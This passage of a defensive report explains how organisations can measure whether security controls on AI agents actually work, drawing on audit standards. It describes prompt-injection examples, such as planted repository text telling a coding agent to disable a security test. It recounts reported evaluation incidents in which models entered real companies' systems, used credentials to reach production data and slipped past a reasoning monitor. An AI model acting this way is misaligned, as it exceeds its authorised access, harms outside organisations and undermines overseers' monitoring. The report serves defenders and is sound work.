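# Measuring whether security controls on AI agents work, and what to report to leadership

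## AI agents, the controls placed on them and who answers for them

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system that answers questions in a chatbot, chooses and carries out actions through tools, with some independence from step-by-step instruction. A tool is any function the model can call to look up or change something outside itself, for example to search a database, send an email or make a bank payment. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding or a harness, passes its requests to the tools and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent in much the same way, as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that gives it tools for "a range of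 discretionary actions". Larger systems may contain several sub-agents.

Organisations that run AI agents put security controls on them. A control is any rule, technical limit, check or procedure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a spending cap or a policy that a manager must approve refunds. Organisations need to measure whether their controls work, because a control may exist only in a policy document. The people who decide how much an agent may do also need to know how reliable those measurements are.

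### An invoice handled three ways

*Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent handle an invoice. The employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd, and either proceeds or asks someone. The program applies fixed rules very quickly and stops when an invoice falls outside them. The agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing.

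Suppose the agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company's rules may well permit the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody assigned the agent that task. An employee would recognise the new commitment and escalate it. The conventional program would stop because it has no rule for the case. The agent may infer that renewal helps with the invoice task and pay for it.

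This failure is easy to miss because every check on the payment itself worked correctly. A credential (the password, key or token that opens a system) determines whether the agent can reach the payment system, but not whether this payment was part of its task. The company now has a contract it never decided to sign, yet its security team could truthfully report that the payment limit held on every transaction that month.

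That case involved no attacker. When there is one, the usual method is prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. It works because documents and tool responses reach the model alongside the user's request and can steer it just as directly. Six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in joint guidance that an attacker might hide instructions in a phishing email so that an agent monitoring the inbox downloads malware (*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners, May 2026). The guidance also describes an agent that goes wrong without an attacker. If told to maximise a system's uptime, it might switch off security updates to avoid reboots.

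*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA mainly for developers of highly capable agents, separates these cases. It reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so a successful prompt injection does not count as one. The distinction helps investigators work out what to repair, but a control has to work in both cases. The payment system should refuse an unauthorised payment whether a criminal manipulated the agent or the agent made a bad inference.

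### Reach and blast radius

How much control an agent needs depends on what it could do. OpenAI distinguishes three quantities. An agent's *reachable surface* is all the data, systems, actions and destinations it can reach. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm it could still do despite the enforced security controls. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result it can cause before an independent decision is required.

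An agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies has a broad reachable surface, because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. If a person must approve each message before it goes out, that limits what the agent can send. But the agent has already read the records by then, and the approval doesn't block any other path by which it could disclose them. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both data access and outbound effects.

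Effective blast radius is the most useful of these ideas for measuring controls, and the easiest to get wrong. Its definition subtracts only the controls that are *enforced*. If a company also subtracts controls that are in its policy but that nobody has switched on, it will underestimate how much damage an agent can do.

### The controls themselves

The first control is an agent inventory, the organisation's record of its agents and their owners, purposes, access and approval status. An owner is the named person who answers for an agent and can have it changed or stopped. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend periodically comparing the inventory with the agents that are live, and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is missing from it. Because an unregistered agent then cannot access anything, staff have a good reason to register it.

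Limited access, or "least privilege", means giving an agent only the data, tools and time its task requires. To show the risk of broader access, the six agencies describe a procurement agent that can reach finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits the agent's privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program to use its greater ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. It recommended a distinct identity for each agent and, where possible, short-lived credentials, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

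Some limits should be enforced by the affected system rather than the agent. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the code repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. Telling the agent to ignore such text is a weak defence because the model may fail to follow the instruction. A repository that rejects the package is a much stronger defence because it does not depend on how the model interprets the text. For the same reason, payment thresholds belong in the payment system, and blocks on data transfers belong at the edge of the network. The NCSC likewise warned against relying solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework.

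Human approval covers actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as sending funds, changing records or contacting customers. According to ASD's ACSC and its partners, system designers or operators should decide which actions need approval and should never leave that choice to the agent. The approver needs to see the proposed effect, the resource it touches and the destination, because the name of a familiar service alone gives them very little to assess.

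Monitoring means recording what agents do and raising an alert when something looks wrong. OpenAI recommends that companies log, at a minimum, who started the task, which agent ran it, what action it took and where, what approvals applied, and what changed as a result.

The last controls are stopping an agent and revoking its credentials, which are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token that another service will still accept, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. A company that has practised only one of them may discover during an incident that it is not enough.

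Security practitioners commonly sort controls by whether they prevent harm, detect it or correct it. For the invoice agent, the sorting looks like this:

| Control | Kind | On the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and ownership | Prevents if systems refuse unlisted agents; detects if someone compares the list with what is running | A finance manager answers for the agent and can have it stopped |
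| Limited access | Prevents | The agent can submit approved invoices and has no access to contract signing |
| Limits at the affected system | Prevents | The payment system rejects any amount above a threshold |
| Human approval | Prevents | The renewal waits until a manager agrees to the new commitment |
| Monitoring | Detects | An alert tells staff that the agent tried to pay for something outside its task |
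| Stopping and revoking | Corrects | Staff end the task, cancel the credentials and reverse the payment if they can |

What counts as success depends on the kind of control. A preventive control succeeds when the harmful action never completes. An alert has to come early enough for someone to act on it, and a stop has to end the activity everywhere, including in services the agent has already called.

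### Why agents are hard to measure

Unlike most conventional software, agents often behave differently when given the same task twice. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent may respond differently to prompts that look identical because models work partly by chance, because the surrounding text in the model's context differs, or because something in the environment has changed. One good test result is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a payroll program. The agencies add that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, in which case the results may not show how they behave in normal use.

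An agent can also change after it is tested. OpenAI points out that a connector that can only read data today may gain write access after an update. The supplier may make that update without anyone at the company using the agent changing anything. Replacing the model behind an agent can also change how it behaves. Test results from March may therefore no longer apply in June.

Identity is a separate problem. An agent may work through an employee's account or share a key with other agents, so the log shows what looks like a legitimate user's normal activity. In the procurement case, the attacker acted under a trusted agent's identity, so the audit records looked normal and detection came late. How to do better is partly an open question. In the draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked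 how systems should link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation, and how anyone can establish least privilege for software whose required actions are hard to predict. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the listing for a conference session that November on NIST's next steps.

Agents may start other agents and delegate parts of a task to them, in chains that operators cannot always see. Some tools also act outside the boundary of the monitoring system. As a result, the denominator of any percentage reported for these systems can grow within an afternoon without anyone recording it.

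The six agencies warn that existing evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, and that such gaps can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". That seems right for the question "is this agent secure?", but it is too pessimistic for narrower questions. For example, a payment system is conventional software, so a tester can check whether it rejects transfers above its threshold, however erratically the agent behaves. Controls outside the model are easier to measure than controls that depend on the model's judgement, which is one more reason to prefer them. Respondents to NIST's request for information took a similar middle view. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents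 but need adapting.

### Who answers for an agent

OpenAI says that the person or organisation that deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. OpenAI has an interest in that answer because it sells agents, but the alternative is hard to defend, since only the deploying organisation knows what task it meant to hand over. A provider that runs the whole agent platform often takes on more of the work of securing the service and keeping each customer's data separate. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what data it may read and when a person must approve its actions.

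Within the organisation, an agent's owner answers for it. Above the owners, executives and board members allot money and decide whether to deploy an agent, whether to let it reach more systems or act with less supervision, how much remaining risk to accept, and when to switch an agent off. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes the NCSC as saying that an agent is not ready to deploy if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

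Leadership also has to choose between conflicting advice on which tasks to give agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. OpenAI's guide assumes that agents will work with payments and customer records, and focuses on the limits placed on them. A board that strictly follows the agencies' advice needs fairly little measurement, but one that allows riskier uses is relying on its controls to contain the added risk and ought to know whether they work.

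In an invented example, an insurer's inventory lists 400 AI agents, of which 388 have a named owner and 12 do not. Together the agents carry out 10,000 consequential actions a month, meaning payments, changes to live systems, transfers of sensitive data and messages that materially affect someone outside the company. The insurer's board is deciding whether the agents that settle small claims should start settling larger ones.

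## The difference between a control that is defined and one that works

If the insurer's board asks whether the controls on its claims agents work, a "yes" from staff could mean any of four things. A control is *defined* if a policy or design document sets it out. It is *in place* if someone has built it and switched it on for the agents it should cover. It is *operating* if it ran as designed every time it should have over a stated period. It is *effective* if, when it operates, it prevents or limits the harm it is meant to stop.

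Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, and each takes more work to verify than the one before. Anyone can find a policy in a few minutes, but finding out whether a control stops a determined attacker may take weeks, so busy people are tempted to offer the policy as evidence that the control works.

### One rule, four claims

Suppose the insurer has a rule that agents may send data outside the company only to destinations on an approved list. (All the insurer's figures here are invented.) The control is defined, because the rule appears in the security policy and a design document explains how to enforce it. Under that design, all traffic leaving an agent should pass through a gateway, a server that checks each destination against the list and blocks traffic to any that isn't on it.

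The control is in place for only 360 of the 400 registered agents. The other 40 run on a software supplier's platform, and their traffic does not pass through the insurer's network. The person who wrote the policy had all 400 in mind, but the engineer who built the gateway did not know about the 40. Both could honestly tell the board that they had done their part.

The gateway also stops refusing forbidden transfers for three days in April. On 10 April, an engineer investigating slow connections sets it to only record them and forgets to change it back. Inspectors who check the gateway on 1 April and 30 April find it refusing forbidden destinations both times. For the 360 agents, the control was in place on both dates, but it did not operate continuously throughout April.

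In May the insurer moves the remaining 40 agents behind the gateway and nobody changes the setting, so the control now operates all month. But the approved list includes a popular file-storage service that the claims department uses, and the gateway checks only the name of the service. It does not distinguish the insurer's account from anyone else's. If an agent saves customer files to a stranger's account there, the gateway allows the transfer. The control operates as designed but is not effective against this kind of transfer.

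Partial failures multiply. Suppose agents attempt 100 forbidden transfers in April, spread evenly across the agents and the days. The gateway covers 90% of the agents, so 90 of the transfers pass through it. It enforces the rule on 27 days out of 30, so 81 of those 90 arrive when it can refuse them. If it recognises four in five, it stops about 65:

share stopped = share covered × share of those arriving while the gateway enforces × share of those refused = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65

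None of the three percentages would look alarming on a slide, yet about a third of the forbidden transfers get out. The assumption of an even spread is also optimistic, because an attacker who learned about the 40 uncovered agents would use those, and the gateway would stop none of the transfers.

A control can work before anyone has defined it. An engineer might block uploads from one server without telling anyone, and the block could work well for years. Then a colleague rebuilds the server, finds no document mentioning the block, and leaves it out. A written policy doesn't enforce a control by itself, but it gives people a reason to notice when the control is missing.

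### Where the distinctions come from

Auditors made most of these distinctions long before AI agents existed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its *AS 2201*, which covers audits of controls over financial reporting, an auditor tests a control in two ways. The auditor tests *design effectiveness* by determining whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. To test *operating effectiveness*, the auditor determines whether the control is operating as designed and whether the person performing it has that competence and authority.

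The second term, "operating effectiveness", corresponds to *operating* in the list above, although it sounds like a finding that the control achieves its purpose. An auditor could accurately report that the insurer's gateway showed operating effectiveness throughout May, while customer files were leaving through the storage service, because the flaw was in the design.

Auditors normally look for flaws in a control's design by questioning staff, watching the work and reading documents. The PCAOB considers a walkthrough that includes these steps, in which the auditor follows one transaction from start to finish, ordinarily sufficient to evaluate design. That is reasonable for a control such as matching invoices to purchase orders, because a competent reader can see from the procedure whether it would catch a duplicate. It is much less reasonable for a filter meant to recognise prompt injection,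 because nobody can tell from a design document how a language model will respond to text that an attacker has not yet written. Evaluating the design of a control on an agent therefore often requires testing it.

The PCAOB is also more forgiving about exceptions, the cases in which a control did not run as designed. An auditor can consider a control effective despite some deviations, because financial controls offer reasonable rather than absolute assurance. That tolerance suits accounts, where a few small errors may not matter, better than data transfers, because an agent could have sent out the whole customer database during the three days in April. This report defines *operating* more strictly, as running "every time it should have", so the insurer has to disclose those three days and let the board judge them.

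The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *4025 Internal Controls* (2020), a manual for its audit teams, separates "in place" from "operating" more explicitly. A control is in place, or implemented, if it functioned at one point in time, and operating if it keeps functioning over time. Auditors evaluate design first, because there is little point in checking whether someone has implemented a control that could not do the job. One design question is whether the control covers everything it should. For example, a review of payment accuracy is incomplete if staff do not perform it on every type of benefit.

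Companies that buy software see the same distinction in SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls. A Type 1 report covers a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period (Schellman, *SOC 2 Guidance Observations and Attestation Update*, 2011). A Type 2 report also addresses whether the controls operate over time as the supplier claims (Pierce, *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, 2026).

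According to its cover, ANS Group's *ANS 2025 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2025) covers the suitability of the design and the operating effectiveness of the British managed IT provider's security controls from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025. It does not show how those controls ran in August 2025. A Type 1 report on the insurer's gateway dated 30 April would have confirmed that the gateway was switched on. A competent Type 2 examination of the whole month should have found the three missing days, provided the auditors looked at the records for those days.

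NIST's guidance comes closest to covering the full set of claims. Its Special Publication 800-53A (NIST, 2022), last fully revised in January 2022, contains procedures for assessing the controls in its main security catalogue. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, such an assessment is meant to find out whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". Those phrases correspond to *in place*, *operating* and *effective*. The catalogue and the organisation's own security plan define the controls.

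A separate NIST guide deals with putting numbers on all this. Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024), in *Measurement Guide for Information Security*, also known as SP 800-55, sort security measures into four types:

- *Implementation* measures track progress in setting up controls, usually as percentages.
- *Effectiveness* measures show how well controls are working and whether they achieve the desired results.
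- *Efficiency* measures concern speed, including how soon a control gives useful feedback and how quickly someone deals with the problem.
- *Impact* measures express the consequences for the organisation, such as money saved, fines or public trust.

The insurer's April figure, 90% of agents behind the gateway, measures implementation. The share of forbidden test transfers that the gateway blocks would measure effectiveness, and the minutes between an attempted transfer and a person's response would measure efficiency. The cost of data leaks over a year would measure impact.

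These types are useful but coarser than the four claims. Schroeder and colleagues' examples of implementation measures include both the percentage of systems with an approved security plan and the percentage with correctly configured password policies. The plan shows that someone has defined the controls, while the configuration shows that one of them is in place. A dashboard figure of "95% implemented" could mean either. Effectiveness measures can also mix how reliably a control ran with how much harm it stopped.

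| Claim | AS 2201 | SOC 2 | SP 800-53A | SP 800-55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined | Starting point for the test of design | Both types | Catalogue and security plan | Implementation |
| In place | No separate test | Type 1 on a date, Type 2 over a period | "Implemented correctly" | Implementation |
| Operating | Operating effectiveness | Type 2 only | "Operating as intended" | Effectiveness |
| Effective | Design effectiveness, ordinarily judged by walkthrough | Suitability of design, both types | "Producing the desired outcome" | Effectiveness |

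Impact measures have no row because they describe how the organisation fared more than how any one control performed. Schroeder and colleagues note that executives seek them out, but a year without fines may be due to good controls or to a lack of attackers, and you can't tell which from the figure alone.

### From "the logs show it ran" to "we are protected"

Security teams rarely claim that a policy alone protects anyone. The usual argument is longer and sounds much better:

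1. The policy exists.
2. The control is switched on.
3. The logs show that it ran.
4. So we are protected.

A policy can exist without settling what counts as a breach. Many companies rent the language model behind an agent from an outside provider, so whatever the agent reads is sent to that provider's servers. Under a literal reading of "agents may not send data outside the company", such an agent breaks the rule every time it does anything. Presumably the insurer means to allow this, but unless the approved list includes the model provider, the exception is unwritten. Engineers will then interpret the rule differently, and nobody can count violations. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's design questions include whether it is clear what is and is not a deviation.

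The statement "the control is switched on" leaves out which agents it covers and since when. It may be based on an administration screen, which shows what the gateway should do with traffic that reaches it but doesn't show traffic that takes another route. A better check is to attempt a harmless forbidden transfer from the machine where the agent runs and see whether it fails. This tests only one route from one machine on one day, so the insurer has to repeat it wherever agents run and whenever the setup changes.

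The logs show only that the gateway ran on the transfers that reached it. The 40 agents on the supplier's platform left no entries in April's gateway log, so the log could be clean no matter where those agents sent data. The insurer can find part of this gap by comparing the log with an independent count from its network equipment. If the equipment recorded 52,000 outbound connections from agents in April and the gateway logged 49,500 decisions (both figures are invented), then 2,500 connections bypassed the gateway and someone should find out why. The comparison still misses the supplier's platform, because that traffic never crosses the insurer's network.

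Even in complete logs, a month without a refusal could mean that no agent tried anything forbidden, or that the gateway failed to recognise what the agents tried. Security teams can distinguish between these explanations with a seeded test, in which they deliberately introduce a harmless violation to see whether the control catches it. Many companies already test their staff in a similar way. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of a phishing test, in which a company sends employees fake malicious emails and records who responds.

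*So we are protected* doesn't follow from the first three statements, even if they are all true. It also requires that the control stop the harm whenever it runs. People tend to leave that premise out because the log seems to establish it, but it doesn't. In May, the log had an entry marked as permitted for every transfer to the file-storage service, and each entry counted as a successful run.

"Protected" also doesn't specify what the company is protected from, or for how long. The gateway doesn't stop an agent from deleting records inside the company. Test evidence also becomes less reliable over time. The PCAOB holds that testing over a longer period and testing closer to the date of the conclusion both provide more evidence, and auditors have to balance the two. Because agents can change after a test, recent evidence probably matters more for them than for most software.

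When managers say that nothing has gone wrong so far, auditors give this little weight. Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error and on how large the error could be, whether or not one has occurred.

For a simple rule such as a payment threshold, records that the control ran are fairly good evidence that it worked. The PCAOB treats an automated control as generally lower risk than one that relies on a person, if the company's general IT controls are sound. Records that a control ran are weaker evidence when it has to judge meaning or intent, as a prompt-injection filter does. It is also easier to show that a control fails than that it works, because one forbidden transfer that gets through shows that the control is not fully effective, while a refusal shows only that it worked that time.

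### A test environment that should have been offline

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The control that failed was similar to the insurer's rule. The test environment was supposed to have no internet connection.

Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can attack computers. In one kind of test, called capture the flag, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's machine. Anthropic switches off some of its usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the underlying model can do, so safety depends mostly on isolating the test environment. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the environments involved in the four incidents.

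Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Claude's prompts stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner and reported that neither company had known about it.

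Of the four claims, only *in place* plainly failed. Anthropic had defined the isolation clearly enough to mention it in every prompt, but nobody had cut the connection. There was no control to operate, so the logs could not have shown an operating failure.

Even the definition may have been weaker than it looked. An anonymous source quoted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that each side had its own expectations of how evaluations that typically use the internet would run. This is only one source, but the claim fits with the "misunderstanding" in Anthropic's account. If the source is right, the two sides were relying on different definitions, and each had reason to think the other was using the same one.

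The sentence "You have no internet access" in the prompt described a barrier that someone else was supposed to build. It looked like a control but could not close a connection. It may also have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) recommends phrasing such boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. This is an improvement, but an instruction still depends on the model following it.

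A routine check before each run would have exposed the fault. A script inside the environment tries to contact a harmless outside address that the testers own, using every route the machine has, and the run does not start if any attempt succeeds. Anthropic named careful validation of all internet paths as one of the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner, and it now expects evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026 and Anthropic found it in August, so such a check could have revealed the fault months earlier.

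Real-time monitoring would also have helped. Anthropic reported in a longer assessment on 9 September that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person would have had plenty of time to respond to an alert. But Anthropic monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time, and mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The affected organisations did not raise the alarm either. When Anthropic contacted two of them in July, neither had detected the activity, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that a control works.

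The September assessment includes two other controls that fail at different points. Anthropic found that the cyber safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it had analysed in depth. Those safeguards were effective against this behaviour but, by design, not in place during the tests. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. In a replay of the incident that worried Anthropic most, which involved Claude Mythos 5, the monitor was operating but not effective: it missed the incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

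In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude kept describing the targets as simulated in its reasoning. By September, it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had pursued their task recklessly. In reruns of the Mythos 5 case, making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its judgement was not a reliable second barrier.

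Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That seems right for these incidents, because the models used a connection that was already open. It doesn't show that isolation would hold against a model that tries to break out. In a separate case that OpenAI disclosed in July, the isolation was in place and an agent got past it through a previously unknown flaw. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) also notes this difference. A connection check before that run might well have passed, because the isolation was in place but not effective. Finding the flaw in advance would have required trying to escape. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have the model try this, under close human supervision, before an evaluation begins.

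Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* quotes a statement in which Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues were behind the Google case and those at other companies, and that it had since fixed all the known issues.

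These three cases look more like one supplier's fault reaching three customers than independent signs that AI companies are careless about isolation. That is arguably more worrying for an ordinary company, because it too will run agents on platforms that someone else has configured. The insurer's 40 agents on a supplier's platform are in that position, and a contract promising isolation would define the control but would not show that it works.

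Anthropic's first review for further incidents covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed another set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The fourth incident was in that set, and Anthropic found it only while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The insurer would repeat the first review's mistake if it tested its gateway only on the 400 agents it knows about.

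## Counting agents and checking that their owners are real

The insurer's 400 agents are the ones that somebody registered. When its staff report that 97% of agents have a named owner, they mean 97% of those 400, and the figure leaves out every agent that runs without an entry in the inventory. (All the insurer's figures in this section are invented.) Two fractions put the missing agents back into the count:

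inventory coverage = running agents in the inventory ÷ all running agents

ownership coverage = running agents with a real owner ÷ all running agents

The denominator for both inventory coverage and ownership coverage is the population, meaning every agent running at the company, recorded or not. Nobody can look that number up. If the number of inventory entries is used instead, inventory coverage is 100% whatever the inventory contains, and ownership coverage becomes the share of entries with the owner field filled in.

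The easy version also rewards the wrong behaviour. The insurer could raise its ownership figure from 97% to 100% by deleting the 12 entries that have no owner, even though the agents would keep running. If an engineer found 30 unregistered agents and added them without owners, the figure would fall to 90% (388 of 430). An executive who saw only the percentages would think the deletion was progress and the search was a setback.

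### What counts as one agent

The definition of an AI agent doesn't determine when to count two agents as one. Suppose an engineer copies the motor claims agent and gives the copy to the home insurance team. The code is identical, but the copy reads different records, and a different manager would have to stop it.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had a dispute of this kind with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS developed an AI tool to help choose tax returns to audit for research, and that two other business units now use it to choose returns to audit for noncompliance. The IRS listed all three uses as one entry because their goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries because each use has its own risks and affects different taxpayers. GAO's view is better for security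 purposes, because a copy with its own access or owner can fail separately and therefore needs its own entry.

A sub-agent that runs for four minutes will be gone before anyone could register it, so the practical unit to count is the parent agent that starts it. The parent's entry should record how many sub-agents it may start and what access they inherit. If a sub-agent receives a credential that outlasts the task, the sub-agent should have its own entry.

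An assistant inside bought software is an agent if it can act, for instance by sending messages or changing records. If it only summarises a page on request, it isn't an agent, though a supplier's update could make it one. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal AI inventories, which cover far more than agents. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) generally requires agencies to include AI embedded in other systems and AI that a third party built for them.

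Coding agents on laptops are harder to count. OMB lets an agency report "generating code using AI" once, however many offices do it, unless the use is high-impact (roughly, its output is a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety). This keeps a public list readable but works badly for a security team, because a coding agent may have all of its developer's access. The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries, and 73% said their agents may modify code, pipeline configurations or production environments (Riley, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*).

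The counting rule can affect coverage more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose 300 developers run a coding agent that has one entry in the insurer's inventory. If the tool counts as one agent, there are 500 agents in total and coverage is 400 of 500, or 80%. If each developer's copy counts as an agent, the total is 799, and coverage is 50% (400 of 799) if the entry covers only one copy or 87% (699 of 799) if it covers them all. Any of these figures could be fair, provided the insurer prints the rule beside it. Below, the insurer counts the tool once and records the number of copies and their access in the entry.

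### Finding agents that nobody registered

To find unregistered agents, a company has to look at traces they leave in records that other people keep for other reasons. Each kind of record has its own gaps:

| Where to look | What turns up | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Identity systems, which issue accounts, keys and tokens | Agents with their own accounts, and what those accounts can reach | Agents that use an employee's account or a shared key |
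| Network records | Machines that regularly contact a model provider | Agents on a supplier's platform, models on the company's own hardware, laptops outside the network |
| Spending records | Subscriptions, model bills, contracts | Free tools, and agents bundled into software the company already buys |
| Software platforms on which staff build agents | Agents built there, usually with their creators | Scripts and agents built anywhere else |

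Searching identity systems for agents misses many of them. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 53% of respondents said their logs record agent activity under a developer's identity or personal access token, so a search of accounts at those companies would find the developer but not the agent. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* gives similar figures from another survey, in which 43% of organisations use a shared or generic service account for agents, 36% give an agent its own identity, and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. Many do more than one of these, and another 12% are unsure. Only agents with their own identities are easy to find by searching accounts.

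Platform records miss the small programs that staff write to save time. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, respondents most often discovered unknown agents in internal automation or scripting (SecurityBrief New Zealand, *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*, 2026).

Contracts are probably an underused source for counting agents. About 80% of the AI uses in the IRS's June 2025 inventory involved some contracting, yet contracted tools were among those missing from it. GAO recommended that the IRS identify all its contracts involving AI and tell the people responsible for them about the inventory rules.

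All these methods return candidates that a person then has to check. A network record shows that a machine contacted a model provider, but not whether a model was choosing actions or an employee was using a chatbot. This manual work may be why only 9% of respondents in the Palo Alto Networks survey could automatically discover and classify ungoverned AI.

Some agents are unregistered because their builders wanted to avoid the approval process. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services report based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations, some of which still used reviews designed for six-month projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking and go ahead without it. A faster approval process may therefore add more agents to a company's inventory than another scanning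 tool would.

### Estimating how many agents remain hidden

No single search finds every agent, but two incomplete lists can be enough to estimate the total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch and see what share is marked. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the fish they marked are probably about a fifth of the total.

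At the insurer, the inventory serves as the first catch. A team that has not seen the inventory then searches network, spending and platform records and finds 150 running agents. When the team compares the lists, 120 of the 150 turn out to be in the inventory, which is 80%. If the inventory also contains 80% of the agents that the search missed, its 400 entries are 80% of the total:

total ≈ agents in inventory × agents found by search ÷ agents in both = 400 × 150 ÷ 120 = 500

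So inventory coverage is about 80%. Of the estimated 500 agents, 280 appear only in the inventory, 120 appear in both lists and 30 appear only in the search. The insurer can name these 430 agents, but the other 70 are only inferred.

With lists of this size, chance alone gives the total a 95% confidence interval of roughly 465 to 535. The bigger worry is that the method's conditions may not hold, which the interval doesn't account for.

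The main condition is independence, meaning that an agent's chance of being in the inventory is unrelated to its chance of turning up in the search. In a company the two are usually linked. An engineer who skips registration to avoid a slow approval may also run the agent on a personal laptop and pay for it with a personal card. If 100 such agents appear in neither list, they don't change any of the three numbers in the calculation, so the estimate is still 500 when the true total is 600.

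The estimate will be too low even if unregistered agents are only harder to find, rather than completely invisible. The search will then pick up too many well-documented agents, which makes the overlap between the lists too large. An estimate of 500 is therefore better read as "probably at least 500".

Careless record-keeping can instead make the estimate too high. If 10 of the 30 apparently new agents are in the inventory under different names, the overlap is 130 and the estimate falls to about 460. If 40 of the 400 entries describe agents that no longer run, the calculation should use 360, which gives 450. The insurer has to match names and remove outdated entries before calculating the estimate. It also shouldn't search only departments known for poor registration, because that would shrink the overlap and inflate the estimate.

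A seeded test can show which places the search misses. The insurer plants a few harmless unregistered agents on laptops, on a supplier's platform and under an employee's account, without telling the search team. If the team never finds the ones on laptops, the figure of 500 leaves out agents on laptops, and anyone who uses the figure should know that.

### Checking the owners

Typing a name into the owner field is easy, so a name there doesn't show that the agent has a real owner. A real owner is still employed, knows about the agent, can stop it, and responds when asked. The insurer randomly picks 50 of its 388 agents with named owners and checks the owner of each. It samples agents rather than owners because a manager who owns 60 agents would otherwise count only once.

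1. *Still employed.* The checker compares the name with current staff records.
2. *Aware.* The checker asks what the agent does and which systems it can change, before showing the owner the inventory entry.
3. *Able to stop it.* The owner shows how to switch the agent off, or names the colleague who would do so on the owner's instruction. Whether the stop is fast and complete needs a timed drill.
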